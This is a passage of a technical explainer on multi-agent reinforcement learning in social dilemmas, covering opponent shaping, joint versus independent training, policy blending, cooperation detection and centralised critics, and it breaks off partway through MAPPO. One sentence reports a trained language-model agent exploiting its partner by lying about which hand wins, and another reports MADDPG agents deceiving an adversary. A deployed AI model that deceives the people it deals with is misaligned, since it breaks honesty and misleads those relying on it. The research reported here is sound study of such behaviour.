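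A cycle appears in the curves as regular swings, often with one player's return high when the other's is low. Larger batches make the swings clearer instead of removing them, and a lower learning rate slows them. A lagging critic can also cause swings, but extra critic updates should remove those. Cycling is mainly a risk for the defector, since cooperators trained on common reward all pursue the same objective. If a selfish run does cycle, its last checkpoint may represent only one phase of the cycle, so it is worth testing several checkpoints before choosing a reference defector.

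### Taking the partner's learning into account

The most direct way to counter the pull towards defection is opponent shaping, in which an agent considers how its behaviour changes what its partner learns. LOLA, introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, was an early example. A naive learner improves its return against the partner's current policy. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains that a LOLA agent instead improves its return against the policy the partner will have after one more learning step. It differentiates through that step, so its gradient includes the effect of its own policy on the partner's update.

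This favours reciprocity because, by the condition at the start of this section, a selfish partner learns to cooperate if the agent's cooperation depends strongly enough on the partner's last move. By becoming more responsive, the agent moves the partner's next update towards cooperation, and the partner's cooperation is worth 4 per round to the agent. An ordinary policy gradient leaves this benefit out. The benefit doesn't exist in a one-round game, because the agent can't change the direction of the partner's gradient.

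In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat, while naive learners defected. In repeated matching pennies, LOLA agents settled at the random equilibrium, while naive learners did not settle. But LOLA needs either the partner's parameters or a model of them, and it assumes that the partner is naive, which is false for both agents when two LOLA agents play each other. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent assumes it can shape the other without being shaped itself. It also notes that LOLA can move away from stable solutions where ordinary gradient learning would stay. In Tang and colleagues' version of Coins, LOLA agents only partly stopped taking each other's coins.

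LOLA's computational cost also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for language models. Piche and colleagues used a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. It keeps the policy gradient but replaces agent 1's advantage at step $t$ with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k$$

$A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage and $\beta$ sets the strength of the extra term. The term reinforces actions that help the partner if agent 1 has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner if agent 1 has done worse.

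A calculation in the running game shows where this leads. Suppose both players have chosen at random so far, so each round is worth 2 on average, and take $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$. Cooperating now has an average advantage of -1 for the agent and 2 for the partner. After one previous round, the adjusted advantage of cooperating is:

| Previous round (agent, partner) | Agent's advantage in that round | Adjusted advantage of cooperating now |
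|---|---|---|
| Cooperated, cooperated | 1 | 0.62 |
| Cooperated, defected | -3 | -5.86 |
| Defected, cooperated | 3 | 3.86 |
| Defected, defected | -1 | -2.62 |

The agent becomes more likely to cooperate if its partner has just cooperated and less likely if its partner has just defected, which is tit-for-tat.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, with this method and again used no learned critic. In Trust-and-Split, the resulting agents earned 41.6 each when playing one another and 26.2 against defectors. Unconditional cooperators earned only 17.5 against defectors. A new selfish agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate. The same training against a fixed GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, produced an agent that exploited its partner, sometimes by lying about which hand wins.

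The method is not reliable yet. Two of the eight training seeds ended in greedy play, and all three attempts to train another model, Olmo3 7B, ended in malformed output. The method also needs the partner's advantages during training, so the learners are no longer fully independent.

Shaping doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) introduces a method that shapes a partner through interaction alone, without differentiating through the partner's updates. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the shaping agents steered their partners towards outcomes that favoured the shaper. Both agents benefited in a repeated Stag Hunt and in a modified prisoner's dilemma.

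### Independent learners that do cooperate

Weis and colleagues provide the clearest counterexample to the tendency to defect. Their selfish agents learned to cooperate after training against a mixture of other learners and random opponents, without a shaping term or access to another agent's parameters.

The friendliness of the random opponents doesn't seem to explain the result. Among opponents that react only to the learner's last move, with random probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection, only about one in eight reacts strongly enough to make cooperating more rewarding than defecting at the discount factor of 0.99 that Weis and colleagues used. The opponents in the study also reacted to their own last move, so the proportion differs, but defecting is probably the best reply to most of them. Partway through training, the learners defected heavily against random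 opponents that did not resemble tit-for-tat, but became more cooperative with other learners over the course of a game.

Two different algorithms, independent A2C and Predictive Policy Improvement, learned to cooperate when trained with varied opponents and fell back to defection without them. A2C has a critic, but in its best setting for the mixed population, $\lambda$ was 1, so the actor learned from complete returns and the critic served only as a baseline to reduce variance. Predictive Policy Improvement has no separate critic. It trains a network to predict the agent's observations, actions and rewards, estimates the value of each action by simulating 15 rounds inside that network, and makes the better actions more likely. The training population therefore seems to matter more than the critic.

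Varied opponents alone are not enough, however. When Piche and colleagues removed the shaping term but kept earlier versions of their agents as opponents, every run became greedy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the average reward fell from 2.96 to 1. This may be because old copies of an increasingly greedy agent are too similar for the learner to gain much by identifying which one it is facing. The random opponents of Weis and colleagues, by contrast, differed in ways that changed the best reply.

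Cooperation between selfish learners also tends to be fragile. Weis and colleagues got selfish learners to cooperate using small networks in a two-action game, but some pairs of A2C extorters later stopped cooperating. Selfish training with varied partners therefore does not reliably produce a cooperator. Anyone who still trains a defector against a mixed population should track how often it cooperates with each kind of partner, since the population average can hide cooperation with the few that reciprocate.

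## Training both agents as a single learner

Much of the trouble described in the previous section comes from two learners changing at the same time. Joint actor-critic training uses a single learner, which chooses both agents' actions together during training. Each agent then gets its own policy, derived from the shared one. Wang and colleagues used this method to train the baseline policies for their Apple-Pear game.

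### One network and one reward

The network takes in the state of the game and gives a probability for every joint action, meaning every combination of the agents' individual actions. The running prisoner's dilemma has four. A single critic estimates future reward, and the update is the ordinary actor-critic one with a joint action in place of an individual action. The learner needs a single reward, so it gets a weighted sum of the two payoffs:

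$$r_{\text{total}} = u_1 r_1 + u_2 r_2$$

The table shows this reward in the running game for three pairs of weights. Agent 1's move comes first in the column headings.

| Weights $u_1$, $u_2$ | C, C | C, D | D, C | D, D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 3 | -1 | 5 | 1 |

The learner makes both agents cooperate when their weights are equal, but makes agent 1 defect and agent 2 cooperate when the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. It switches once agent 1's weight is more than twice agent 2's, because $5u_1 - u_2$ then exceeds $3u_1 + 3u_2$.

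No pair of positive weights leads to mutual defection, because mutual cooperation is worth three times as much whatever the weights are. Two negative weights would lead to it, but only by training the agents to minimize reward. A single learner can therefore produce two cooperators, or a defector and a cooperator that lets itself be exploited, but not two selfish agents competing with each other.

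*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, warns that a general-sum game may have no suitable single reward. It is always possible to take a weighted sum of the agents' rewards, but choosing the weights means deciding in advance how much each agent's interests count.

The method also becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. Two agents with eight actions each have 64 joint actions, and seven such agents have about 2.1 million. Centralised critics with separate actors, which the next section covers, avoid this problem because no network has to output joint actions.

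### Why the partner stops moving

*An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems* (2025) describes central training as reducing a game with several agents to a single-agent decision problem whose actions are joint actions, so the partner is no longer part of the environment. In the running game with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the joint action (defect, cooperate) earns 3.5 throughout training. But for an independent selfish learner, the value of defecting fell from 4.6 to 1.4 when its partner shifted towards defecting.

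The value of a state depends on what the learner will do next, so the values the critic must estimate still change as the learner improves. But every single-agent actor-critic method has this problem too.

This advantage is smaller than it looks when the agents share a reward, because separate learners are then equivalent to a single one, as noted earlier. Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, proved this for policy gradients. If the agents choose independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of their individual probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

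$$\nabla_{\psi_1} \log\left[\pi_1(a_1)\,\pi_2(a_2)\right] = \nabla_{\psi_1} \log \pi_1(a_1)$$

Agent 2's term disappears because it doesn't depend on agent 1's parameters $\psi_1$. The proof assumes that both agents learn simultaneously from the same games and that their updates use returns directly, without a critic. A joint learner can still help two cooperators because its critic takes the whole game as input and because it can represent policies in which one agent's choice depends on the other's.

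Joint training keeps the partner stationary, but it also replaces the two agents' conflicting objectives with a single one. This removes the conflict that a defector is supposed to learn about.

### What summing out loses

After training, each agent needs a policy that it can use alone. Its probability of choosing an action is the total probability of all joint actions that include it:

$$\pi_1(a_1|s) = \sum_{a_2} \pi^{\text{joint}}(a_1, a_2|s)$$

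Suppose the joint policy gives probabilities of 0.7 to mutual cooperation, 0.1 to each mixed outcome and 0.1 to mutual defection. Summing over agent 2's actions gives agent 1 a cooperation probability of 0.8, and agent 2's is the same. If the two agents then choose their actions independently, each still cooperates 80% of the time, but both cooperate together only 64% of the time instead of 70%, because the correlation between their choices is lost.

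The loss can be much worse. Suppose two people meet in a corridor and pass safely only if they take different sides, with left and right defined from one fixed viewpoint. A joint policy that picks (left, right) half the time and (right, left) half the time never causes a collision. Summing out the other person's action gives each person a policy that goes left with probability 0.5. If they then choose independently, they collide half the time.

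*Decentralized Master-Mind* (Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case with robots that must swap places through a narrow passage, where exactly one of them should go first. Three existing learned systems that choose each agent's action separately made a valid joint choice about half the time. In the paper's new system, agents exchange tentative choices over several rounds before moving, and they made valid joint choices 94.8% of the time with four rounds and 99.9% with twelve. This works for a team, but a baseline policy has to play with unfamiliar agents that don't use its messages.

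Vyaltsev and colleagues also derived the smallest possible mismatch between a joint policy and any set of separate policies. Let $A_i$ be agent $i$'s action, $X_i$ what it knows when it acts, and $X_{-i}$ what only the others know:

$$\text{gap} = TC(A|X) + \sum_i I(A_i; X_{-i}|X_i)$$

The first term, the total correlation, measures how much the actions depend on one another once everything about the situation is known. In the corridor it equals $\log 2$, or one bit, which is the information needed to say which side one walker will take. The second term measures how much an agent's action should depend on things it can't observe.

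Summing out does not address that second problem, because the formula for $\pi_1$ still takes the full state $s$ as input. The agent can therefore use this policy only if it sees the full state. Wang and colleagues met this condition by giving both agents the whole screen. If each agent saw only its surroundings, one would also have to train a new network to imitate the policy from partial observations.

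Summing out often has no connection between the agents' actions to remove. Peshkin and colleagues point out that a fully observed game with a shared reward always has a best joint policy without randomness. If the joint learner has settled on one action for each agent in every state, summing out changes nothing. In the running game with equal weights, mutual cooperation is the only best outcome, so a well-trained joint policy can be split into one policy per agent without loss.

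The risk arises when different joint behaviors are equally good. In Clean Up, for example, it may not matter which of two agents cleans the river while the other eats. An entropy bonus increases the risk because it rewards the joint learner for randomizing between the two options.

Separate learners are better at breaking such ties. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studied a game like the corridor, which pays only if two agents choose different actions. Agents with separate policies settled on one of the two solutions because any small difference between them grew. Two agents that share a policy and see the same thing can't settle on one solution this way. If both choose the first action with probability $p$, they succeed with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most half.

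*Action-Graph Policies* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example, in which exactly two of five drones must climb. If each climbs independently with probability 0.4, exactly two do so only 34.56% of the time. This limit applies only when all five drones use the same probability, though the paper presents it as a limit on independent policies. If two particular drones are assigned to climb, they succeed every time without communicating. The 34.56% figure does apply when a joint policy chooses evenly among all ten pairs and each drone then acts independently on its own marginal probability.

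The remedy is to have the joint policy settle on one of the tied options before separating it, which one can do by reducing the entropy bonus towards the end of training. *More Centralized Training, Still Decentralized Execution* (2022) shows that even when a joint policy links the agents' choices, it can have a counterpart in which they choose independently and get the same expected return. It is also worth playing the separated policies together and comparing their return with the joint policy's to measure how much is lost by summing out the other agent's actions.

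### Wang and colleagues' two games

In the Apple-Pear game, the blue agent prefers the apple and the red agent prefers the pear. Each gets a reward of 1 for its favourite and 0.5 for the other fruit. They can move in four directions, with a penalty of 0.01 per move. If both reach a fruit together, each gets half of what it would have received alone. Before movement penalties, the pair's total reward is 2 if each takes its favourite and 1.5 if one agent takes both. A cooperator leaves the other's favourite alone, while a defector takes any fruit whose reward exceeds the penalty for reaching it.

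In Fruit Gathering, the researchers' version of Gathering, agents have eight actions, including turning, standing still and firing the beam. Two hits from the beam remove an agent for 20 frames. An apple grows back 40 frames after an agent collects it.

The networks were small by current standards. Three convolutional layers processed the screen and fed both the actor and the critic, which each had another layer of 128 units. Training games lasted at most 100 steps. The exploration rate fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first 20,000 steps. The learning rate for Apple-Pear was 0.0001.

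Training in both games also used a replay memory. In Apple-Pear it held 25,000 entries, or at least 250 games if each entry is one step. Old steps don't mislead a joint learner about the partner, because each one records both agents' actions. But an actor that trains on old steps needs a correction for how its own policy has changed, and the paper describes none.

### Attitude weights with opposite meanings

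Wang and colleagues call their weights "attitudes". For independent learners, an agent's attitude multiplies the other agent's reward, so a higher value makes the agent more cooperative, but for a joint learner it multiplies the agent's own reward, so a higher value makes the agent more selfish.

Converting everything to orientation weights removes the confusion. In the joint formula, agent 1's orientation weight is $u_2/u_1$ and agent 2's is $u_1/u_2$.

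| Game and training | Purpose | Attitudes | Orientation weight of agent 1 | Orientation weight of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple-Pear, joint | Cooperators | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Apple-Pear, joint | Agent 1 as defector | 0.75, 0.25 | 1/3 | 3 |
| Fruit Gathering, independent | Cooperators | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fruit Gathering, independent | Defectors | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attitude of 0.5 therefore trained cooperators in both games, but it gave the partner's reward full weight in one and half weight in the other. At a weight of 0.5 in the running game, an independent learner is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Anyone who reuses the attitude value of 0.5 without checking the formula could train a different agent.

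For Apple-Pear, Wang and colleagues tried nine pairs of attitudes, from 0.1 and 0.9 to 0.9 and 0.1. They left out 0 and 1 because an agent with no weight on its own reward stops collecting fruit. Across these pairs, an agent's reward rose gradually with its own attitude. A calculation that ignores distance to the fruit predicts a jump once the attitude passes 2/3, so distance probably matters here, as it does in Coins.

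### Why the two games needed different training

In Apple-Pear, different tastes give the joint learner a reason to divide the fruit. When both attitudes are between 1/3 and 2/3, the total is highest if each agent takes its favourite. In Fruit Gathering, an apple is worth the same to both agents, so any difference in attitudes, however small, makes it best for the favoured agent to collect every apple. Wang and colleagues expected this result, so they trained the agents independently.

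Equal attitudes would also have caused a problem. The joint learner's reward would not depend on which agent ate each apple, so one agent could stand still while the other collected all the apples it could reach. This would earn less than having both agents collect, but the reward would not favor an even split over an uneven one with the same total.

A jointly trained defector would also have had little reason to learn to fire the beam, even though Wang and colleagues treat frequent shooting as defection in this game. If the same learner controls the rival and already keeps it away from the apples, shooting it gains nothing.

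The Apple-Pear defectors have a milder version of this problem, because each came from a separate run in which its partner learned to yield. When the researchers later put the two together, neither had trained against an opponent that went for the same fruit, so the payoff for mutual defection was measured in a situation the agents had not trained for. Joint training is a reasonable way to produce cooperators in a small, fully visible game, but independent self-play is better for producing defectors.

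### How strong the case for joint training is

Wang and colleagues give two reasons to prefer joint training. Neither agent has to learn alongside a partner whose policy keeps changing, and training is more efficient because both agents use the same network parameters. But independent learners can also share parameters, so only the first reason is specific to joint training.

Wang, Hao and colleagues also trained independent agents on Apple-Pear. They reported that the results were similar but left them out, for lack of space according to *Achieving Cooperation Through Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, a workshop version of the paper. If the results were similar, they don't show an advantage for joint training. The case for it rests on argument, and independent training also produced usable policies in Fruit Gathering.

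*Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif and Atif, 2026) is a detailed comparison that is less favourable to the joint learner. Two predators chased two prey on a grid. The agents were trained using Q-learning with tables, which store a separate value for every state and action. Each independent agent had a table of five actions, while a joint learner had one table of 25 joint actions for its team. Atif and Atif varied the agents' speed and stamina and tested both methods for predators and for prey.

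Centrally trained agents did worse as both predators and prey. The difference was significant in 22 of 24 comparisons on the 5-by-5 grid and in all 24 on the 8-by-8 grid. Centrally trained predators took up to 18.2 more steps to catch their prey, and centrally trained prey were caught up to 24.4 steps sooner.

This is partly due to how the agents used the table. Each central agent averaged the values over all of its partner's possible actions, then picked its own action with the highest average. This resembles summing out, except that it treats all the partner's actions as equally likely. In the corridor game, going left and going right would both average 0.5, so the agents would have no basis for choosing.

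Atif and Atif also tried having both predators carry out the best joint action in the table. In one setting on the small grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, this cut the capture time from 40.8 steps to 23.7. It never helped on the larger grid, where, in 80% to 94% of visits to a state, the predators had never tried the table's best joint action. The central learner had 25 entries to fill for each state instead of 5, so it often had to choose between actions using untested estimates.

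These results may not hold for actor-critic methods, because a neural network can generalise between similar states and a policy gradient doesn't have to fill in a table. The task also didn't require teamwork, since one predator could catch prey alone, and the gap between the methods in equal-speed self-play nearly disappeared without the extra rewards that guided learning. But a joint learner has more combinations to explore in any game, and training for longer won't reliably close the gap. On the small grid, five times as much training roughly doubled it.

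### Blending the two policies

Training a new policy for every degree of cooperation would be expensive, so Wang and colleagues trained only the two extremes and mixed their action probabilities:

$$\pi^{w_c} = w_c\,\pi^c + (1-w_c)\,\pi^d$$

Here $\pi^c$ is the cooperator, $\pi^d$ the defector and $w_c$ the degree of cooperation. The researchers used eleven values of $w_c$ from 0 to 1. These values only rank the policies, so a policy with a degree of 0.6 is more cooperative than one with 0.3 but not necessarily twice as cooperative. When the researchers played the policies against one another, average rewards changed in the expected order.

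Because the policies are mixed at every step, the blend can behave in ways that neither original policy would. Suppose the cooperator walks five steps left to an apple, and the defector walks five steps right to a pear. An even blend moves left or right with equal probability at each step, so it takes 25 steps on average to reach either fruit. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the total penalty is 0.25 instead of 0.05. Blends can also reach positions that neither policy visited in training, where the actions of both are unreliable.

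The alternative is to choose one policy at the start of each game and keep it to the end. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) calls this an episodic mixture policy. The difference matters when a partner stops cooperating after the first defection. A step-by-step blend that is 90% cooperative has only a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) of completing ten rounds of the running game without defecting, compared with 90% for an episodic mixture with the same weight.

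One can also get the episodic mixture's behaviour from a single policy, using a formula that Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, applied to poker. Each policy's share must depend on how likely that policy was to make the choices that led to the current situation:

$$\pi(a|s) \propto w_c\,x_c(s)\,\pi^c(a|s) + (1-w_c)\,x_d(s)\,\pi^d(a|s)$$

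The factor $x_c(s)$ is the probability that the cooperator would have made all the agent's earlier choices, and $x_d(s)$ is the same for the defector. After one step to the left in the example above, $x_d$ is 0, so the agent keeps going left. Computing these factors requires the agent to remember its own moves. Wang and colleagues' formula leaves them out, so the agent can switch between the two policies at every step.

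A step-by-step blend suits Fruit Gathering, where defection largely means firing often, because it produces an agent that fires sometimes. It also lets an agent adjust its cooperation during a game, which Wang and colleagues needed for the next stage. An episodic mixture is safer for a reference agent that has to travel to a goal.

### Detecting how cooperative the partner is

An agent has to judge its partner's behaviour from the screen before it can respond to it. Wang and colleagues trained a network to do this from sequences of frames. It uses LSTM layers, which are recurrent layers designed to retain information over many steps. A second part of the network learns to compress and reconstruct the frames, which helps the shared early layers pick out useful features.

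The training data came from the baseline policies and was labelled 1 for the cooperator and 0 for the defector. The training objective weighted mistakes about defectors twice as heavily as mistakes about cooperators. Fruit Gathering had 4,000 examples for each of four sequence lengths between 40 and 70 frames. Apple-Pear needed sequences of only 3 to 8 frames.

The network was not trained on blended policies, but its average output still rose almost linearly with the true degree of cooperation, which the training objective does not guarantee. The output also depended on how the observing agent was playing, so Wang and colleagues fitted a separate line for each of that agent's degrees of cooperation and used it to correct the output.

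Wang and colleagues tested the detector on blends of the same two policies that supplied its training data. In the workshop version, they argue that it should also work on unfamiliar policies, because it can learn telltale behaviour such as frequent firing. They don't report testing this, and a defector that blocks its rival's path without firing might well look cooperative to the detector.

### The reciprocating rule

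The agent keeps a running estimate $d_t$ of its partner's cooperation and updates it with each new reading $\hat{q}_t$:

$$d_t = (1-\alpha)\,d_{t-1} + \alpha\,\hat{q}_t$$

The agent then plays a blend slightly more cooperative than this estimate. This small extra amount, called the reciprocation level, allows two suspicious agents to escape mutual defection. Suppose the level is 0.05, both agents start at zero cooperation, detection is perfect and $\alpha$ is 1. Each agent detects 0 and plays 0.05, then detects 0.05 and plays 0.10, and both cooperate fully after 20 updates. Without the extra amount, they would stay at zero. If the detector underestimated cooperation by more than 0.05, they would move back towards defection even if they started out highly cooperative.

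In the running game with the same numbers, the rule leads an agent facing a permanent defector to cooperate 5% of the time in the long run. The agent then earns 0.9 per round, close to the 1 it would earn by always defecting. A partner that cooperates with probability $q$ earns $1 - 2q + 4(q + 0.05)$ in the long run, which rises with $q$ until $q = 0.95$. A selfish partner therefore does best by cooperating 95% of the time, earning 3.1 instead of the 3 it would earn by always cooperating. Like the debit threshold in amTFT, the agent's tolerance allows a little cheating.

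The value of $\alpha$ sets how quickly the agent reacts. Wang and colleagues used 1 in Apple-Pear, so the agent followed its latest reading. They used 0.02 in Fruit Gathering, where the estimate covers half the distance to a new value after 34 updates and 95% of it after 148.

### Self-play and switching opponents

When two of these agents played each other, they reached full cooperation from all four combinations of cooperative and defecting starting policies. Apple-Pear agents that both began by defecting needed only a few episodes. Wang and colleagues explain that even a defector often takes its favourite fruit first because it is close, which the detector mistakes for cooperation. This mistake helped the agents reach cooperation. In Fruit Gathering, firing by either agent could make the other defect, so cooperation took longer. The networks did not learn during these games, and only the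 blend changed.

The next opponent switched between the cooperative and defecting baselines on a fixed schedule, at intervals of 50 to 200 episodes in Apple-Pear and 100 to 500 steps in Fruit Gathering. The reciprocating agent earned more than an agent that always cooperated, and the two players together earned more than they did when the agent always defected. Detection was less accurate when the opponent switched often, as would be expected from the slow averaging in Fruit Gathering.

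These two comparisons are weak evidence of reciprocity. Suppose an opponent in the running game cooperates half the time and defects half the time, whatever its partner does. The average payoffs per round are:

| Agent's strategy | Agent's payoff | Total for both |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1 | 5 |
| Always defects | 3 | 3 |
| Matches the opponent perfectly | 2 | 4 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 2 | 4 |

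An agent that ignores its opponent and cooperates at random passes both comparisons as well as one that tracks its opponent perfectly. Always defecting earns the agent the most, because this opponent never retaliates. The payoffs in Wang and colleagues' games may not add up as exactly, but a fixed, equal mix of cooperation and defection would have been a useful control.

A stronger test would use a partner that can learn. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish agent against their frozen amTFT agent in Coins and found that it learned to cooperate. Wang and colleagues report no comparable experiment, so their results don't show whether a selfish learner would learn to cooperate with the reciprocating agent or to fool its detector.

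## Building a centralised critic for agents with different rewards

A joint learner maximises a single reward, so it can't train two selfish agents to compete. A centralised critic makes this possible while using information from every agent. Each agent has its own actor, which chooses actions from that agent's observations alone. The critic takes in all the agents' observations and, in some designs, their actions too. The actors can choose actions without the critic, so researchers discard it after training, and the extra information isn't needed during play. This arrangement is usually called centralised training for decentralised execution.

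Centralised training suits actor-critic methods because only the critic needs the extra information, and a separate network, the actor, chooses the actions. Lowe and colleagues point out that Q-learning has no such separation. A Q-learning agent chooses actions with the value function itself, so that function can't depend on inputs that will be unavailable after training.

"Centralised" describes only the critic's inputs. Amato (2024) explains in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that the critic still estimates the value of the agents' current separate policies, not the value of a policy that a central controller could follow.

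### The general algorithm

Amato gives the algorithm for a team that shares one reward. The version below gives each agent its own training reward $\tilde{r}_i$. Here $h_i$ is agent $i$'s history of observations and actions, and $\mathbf{h}$ is all the agents' histories together.

1. Create an actor $\pi_i(a_i|h_i)$ for each agent, with parameters $\psi_i$, and a critic that estimates a separate value $\hat{V}_i(\mathbf{h})$ for each agent.
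2. Let each agent choose an action from its own history.
3. Record the new observations and raw rewards, extend the histories to $\mathbf{h}'$, and mix the raw rewards into training rewards.
4. Compute a temporal-difference error for each agent:

$$\delta_i = \tilde{r}_i + \gamma \hat{V}_i(\mathbf{h}') - \hat{V}_i(\mathbf{h})$$

5. Move each estimate $\hat{V}_i(\mathbf{h})$ towards $\tilde{r}_i + \gamma \hat{V}_i(\mathbf{h}')$.
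6. Update each actor with its own error:

$$\psi_i \leftarrow \psi_i + \alpha\gamma^t \delta_i \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i|h_i)$$

7. Return to step 2 until training ends, then keep only the actors.

The team version has one reward, one value and one error, and every actor uses that error. Independent actor-critic follows the same steps, except that agent $i$'s critic takes $h_i$ as input instead of $\mathbf{h}$.

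### COMA's counterfactual variance baseline

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, designed COMA for teams that share a reward. In such a team, an agent's error also reflects what its teammates happened to do, which adds noise. COMA compares the value of the agent's action with the average value of the actions it might have taken, while holding the other agents' actions fixed:

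$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i'|h_i)\, Q(s,(a_i',\mathbf{a}_{-i}))$$

Here $\mathbf{a}$ is the joint action and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ contains the other agents' actions. The sum is a baseline for reducing variance. It depends on the other agents' actions but not on agent $i$'s own, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

Suppose both players in the running game receive the common reward and cooperate half the time, so the average return is 4. The table compares COMA's advantage with the usual one.

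| Agent, partner | Common reward | Reward minus average return | COMA's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Cooperates, defects | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Defects, cooperates | 4 | 0 | -1 |
| Defects, defects | 2 | -2 | -1 |

Under the usual calculation, an agent gets no credit for cooperating if its partner defects. COMA always gives cooperation an advantage of 1, which is its true average advantage.

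The idea comes from difference rewards, which compare the team's reward with the reward it would have received if one agent had taken a default action. Calculating them usually requires extra simulations and a sensible choice of default action. COMA uses its critic to make the comparison instead.

COMA's critic network takes the other agents' actions as input and has one output for each action of the agent being evaluated. With seven agents and eight actions each, it needs eight outputs, whereas a critic with one output per joint action would need about 2.1 million.

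Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in StarCraft battles against a version that replaced the counterfactual baseline with an ordinary state value. COMA won more often on all four maps, by 4 to 10 percentage points.

Using COMA with different rewards requires replacing $Q$ with a separate $Q_i$ for each agent, trained on that agent's reward. A selfish agent in the example then gets an advantage of -1 for cooperating, whatever its partner does. However, COMA's convergence proof no longer applies. The proof relies on every actor using the same $Q$, which makes their updates add up to the gradient of one joint return, and agents with different rewards have no such common return.

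### MADDPG's critic for each agent

MADDPG, or multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, already has a separate critic for each agent. Lowe and colleagues designed it for agents whose rewards may conflict. Agent $i$'s critic $Q_i(x, a_1, \ldots, a_N)$ takes in all $N$ agents' actions and $x$, which contains their observations and any other available information about the state. For an actor that chooses actions at random, the gradient is

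$$\nabla_{\psi_i} J_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi_i(a_i|o_i)\, Q_i(x, a_1, \ldots, a_N)\right]$$

where $o_i$ is the agent's own observation. The critic learns towards the target

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, Q_i'(x', a_1', \ldots, a_N')$$

$Q_i'$ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly, and the next actions $a_j'$ come from similarly slow-changing copies of all the agents' policies. If agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects in one round of the running game, agent 1's critic learns a value of -1 and agent 2's critic learns 5 from the same input. Replacing $r_i$ with the mixed reward $\tilde{r}_i$ gives the agent any desired orientation.

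The full method uses deterministic policies $\mu_i$, which output a single action, such as how hard to push in each direction. The actor then follows the slope of the critic's estimate:

$$\nabla_{\psi_i} J_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\psi_i}\mu_i(o_i)\, \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_1, \ldots, a_N)\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\right]$$

This requires actions that can change by tiny amounts, so it can't be applied directly when agents can only cooperate or defect. Lowe and colleagues handled discrete messages with Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth approximation of a discrete choice. For most social dilemmas, the first gradient is simpler to use.

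In one test with conflicting rewards, two agents had to reach one of two landmarks without revealing to an adversary which one was the target. Agents trained with MADDPG learned to cover both landmarks and deceived the adversary about 94% of the time.

### What changes when the critic knows every action

Lowe and colleagues argue that the environment becomes stationary once the critic knows all the actions. Given the state and the joint action, the next state has the same probability whatever policies produced that action:

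$$P(s'|s, a_1, \ldots, a_N, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_N) = P(s'|s, a_1, \ldots, a_N)$$

In one round of the running game, a centralised critic solves this problem completely. An independent critic's value for defecting fell from 4.6 to 1.4 when the partner shifted towards defection. A critic that takes both actions as input has separate values for defecting on a cooperator (5) and for mutual defection (1), and neither changes when the partner's policy does.

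In longer games, the value also includes later rewards, which depend on what the other agents do next. Suppose the game repeats forever with $\gamma = 0.9$ and an agent defects on a cooperator. If both players cooperate from then on, that joint action is worth $5 + 0.9 \times 30 = 32$. If both defect from then on, it is worth $5 + 0.9 \times 10 = 14$. The critic's input is the same in both cases, so the critic has to relearn the value whenever the players' policies change. MADDPG's target is computed using every agent's policy, which makes this dependence explicit.

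Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that changing policies remain a problem, especially in competitive games, where an agent can become too specialised against its current opponents. They therefore train two or three versions of each agent's policy and choose one at random for each game. These ensembles did better than single policies when the two played each other. The same technique could provide varied training partners for a baseline policy, although the researcher would have to decide which version to freeze.

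### MAPPO's centralised state value

Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, use the name MAPPO for PPO with a critic that receives global information. Let $\rho_i$ be the current probability of the agent's action divided by its probability when the agent collected the data. The actor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\right)\right]$$

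plus an entropy bonus. The clip function replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit, which is how PPO limits changes to the policy. The advantages come from generalised advantage estimation with the centralised critic.

The critic estimates a state value $V(s)$ and doesn't receive the current actions. Lowe and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't apply to it, and its estimate for even a single round changes with the other agents' policies. It minimises

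$$\max\left[(V - \hat{R})^2,\ \left(\text{clip}(V, V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon, V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon) - \hat{R}\right)^2\right]$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the discounted return and $V_{\text{old}}$ is the estimate before the update.

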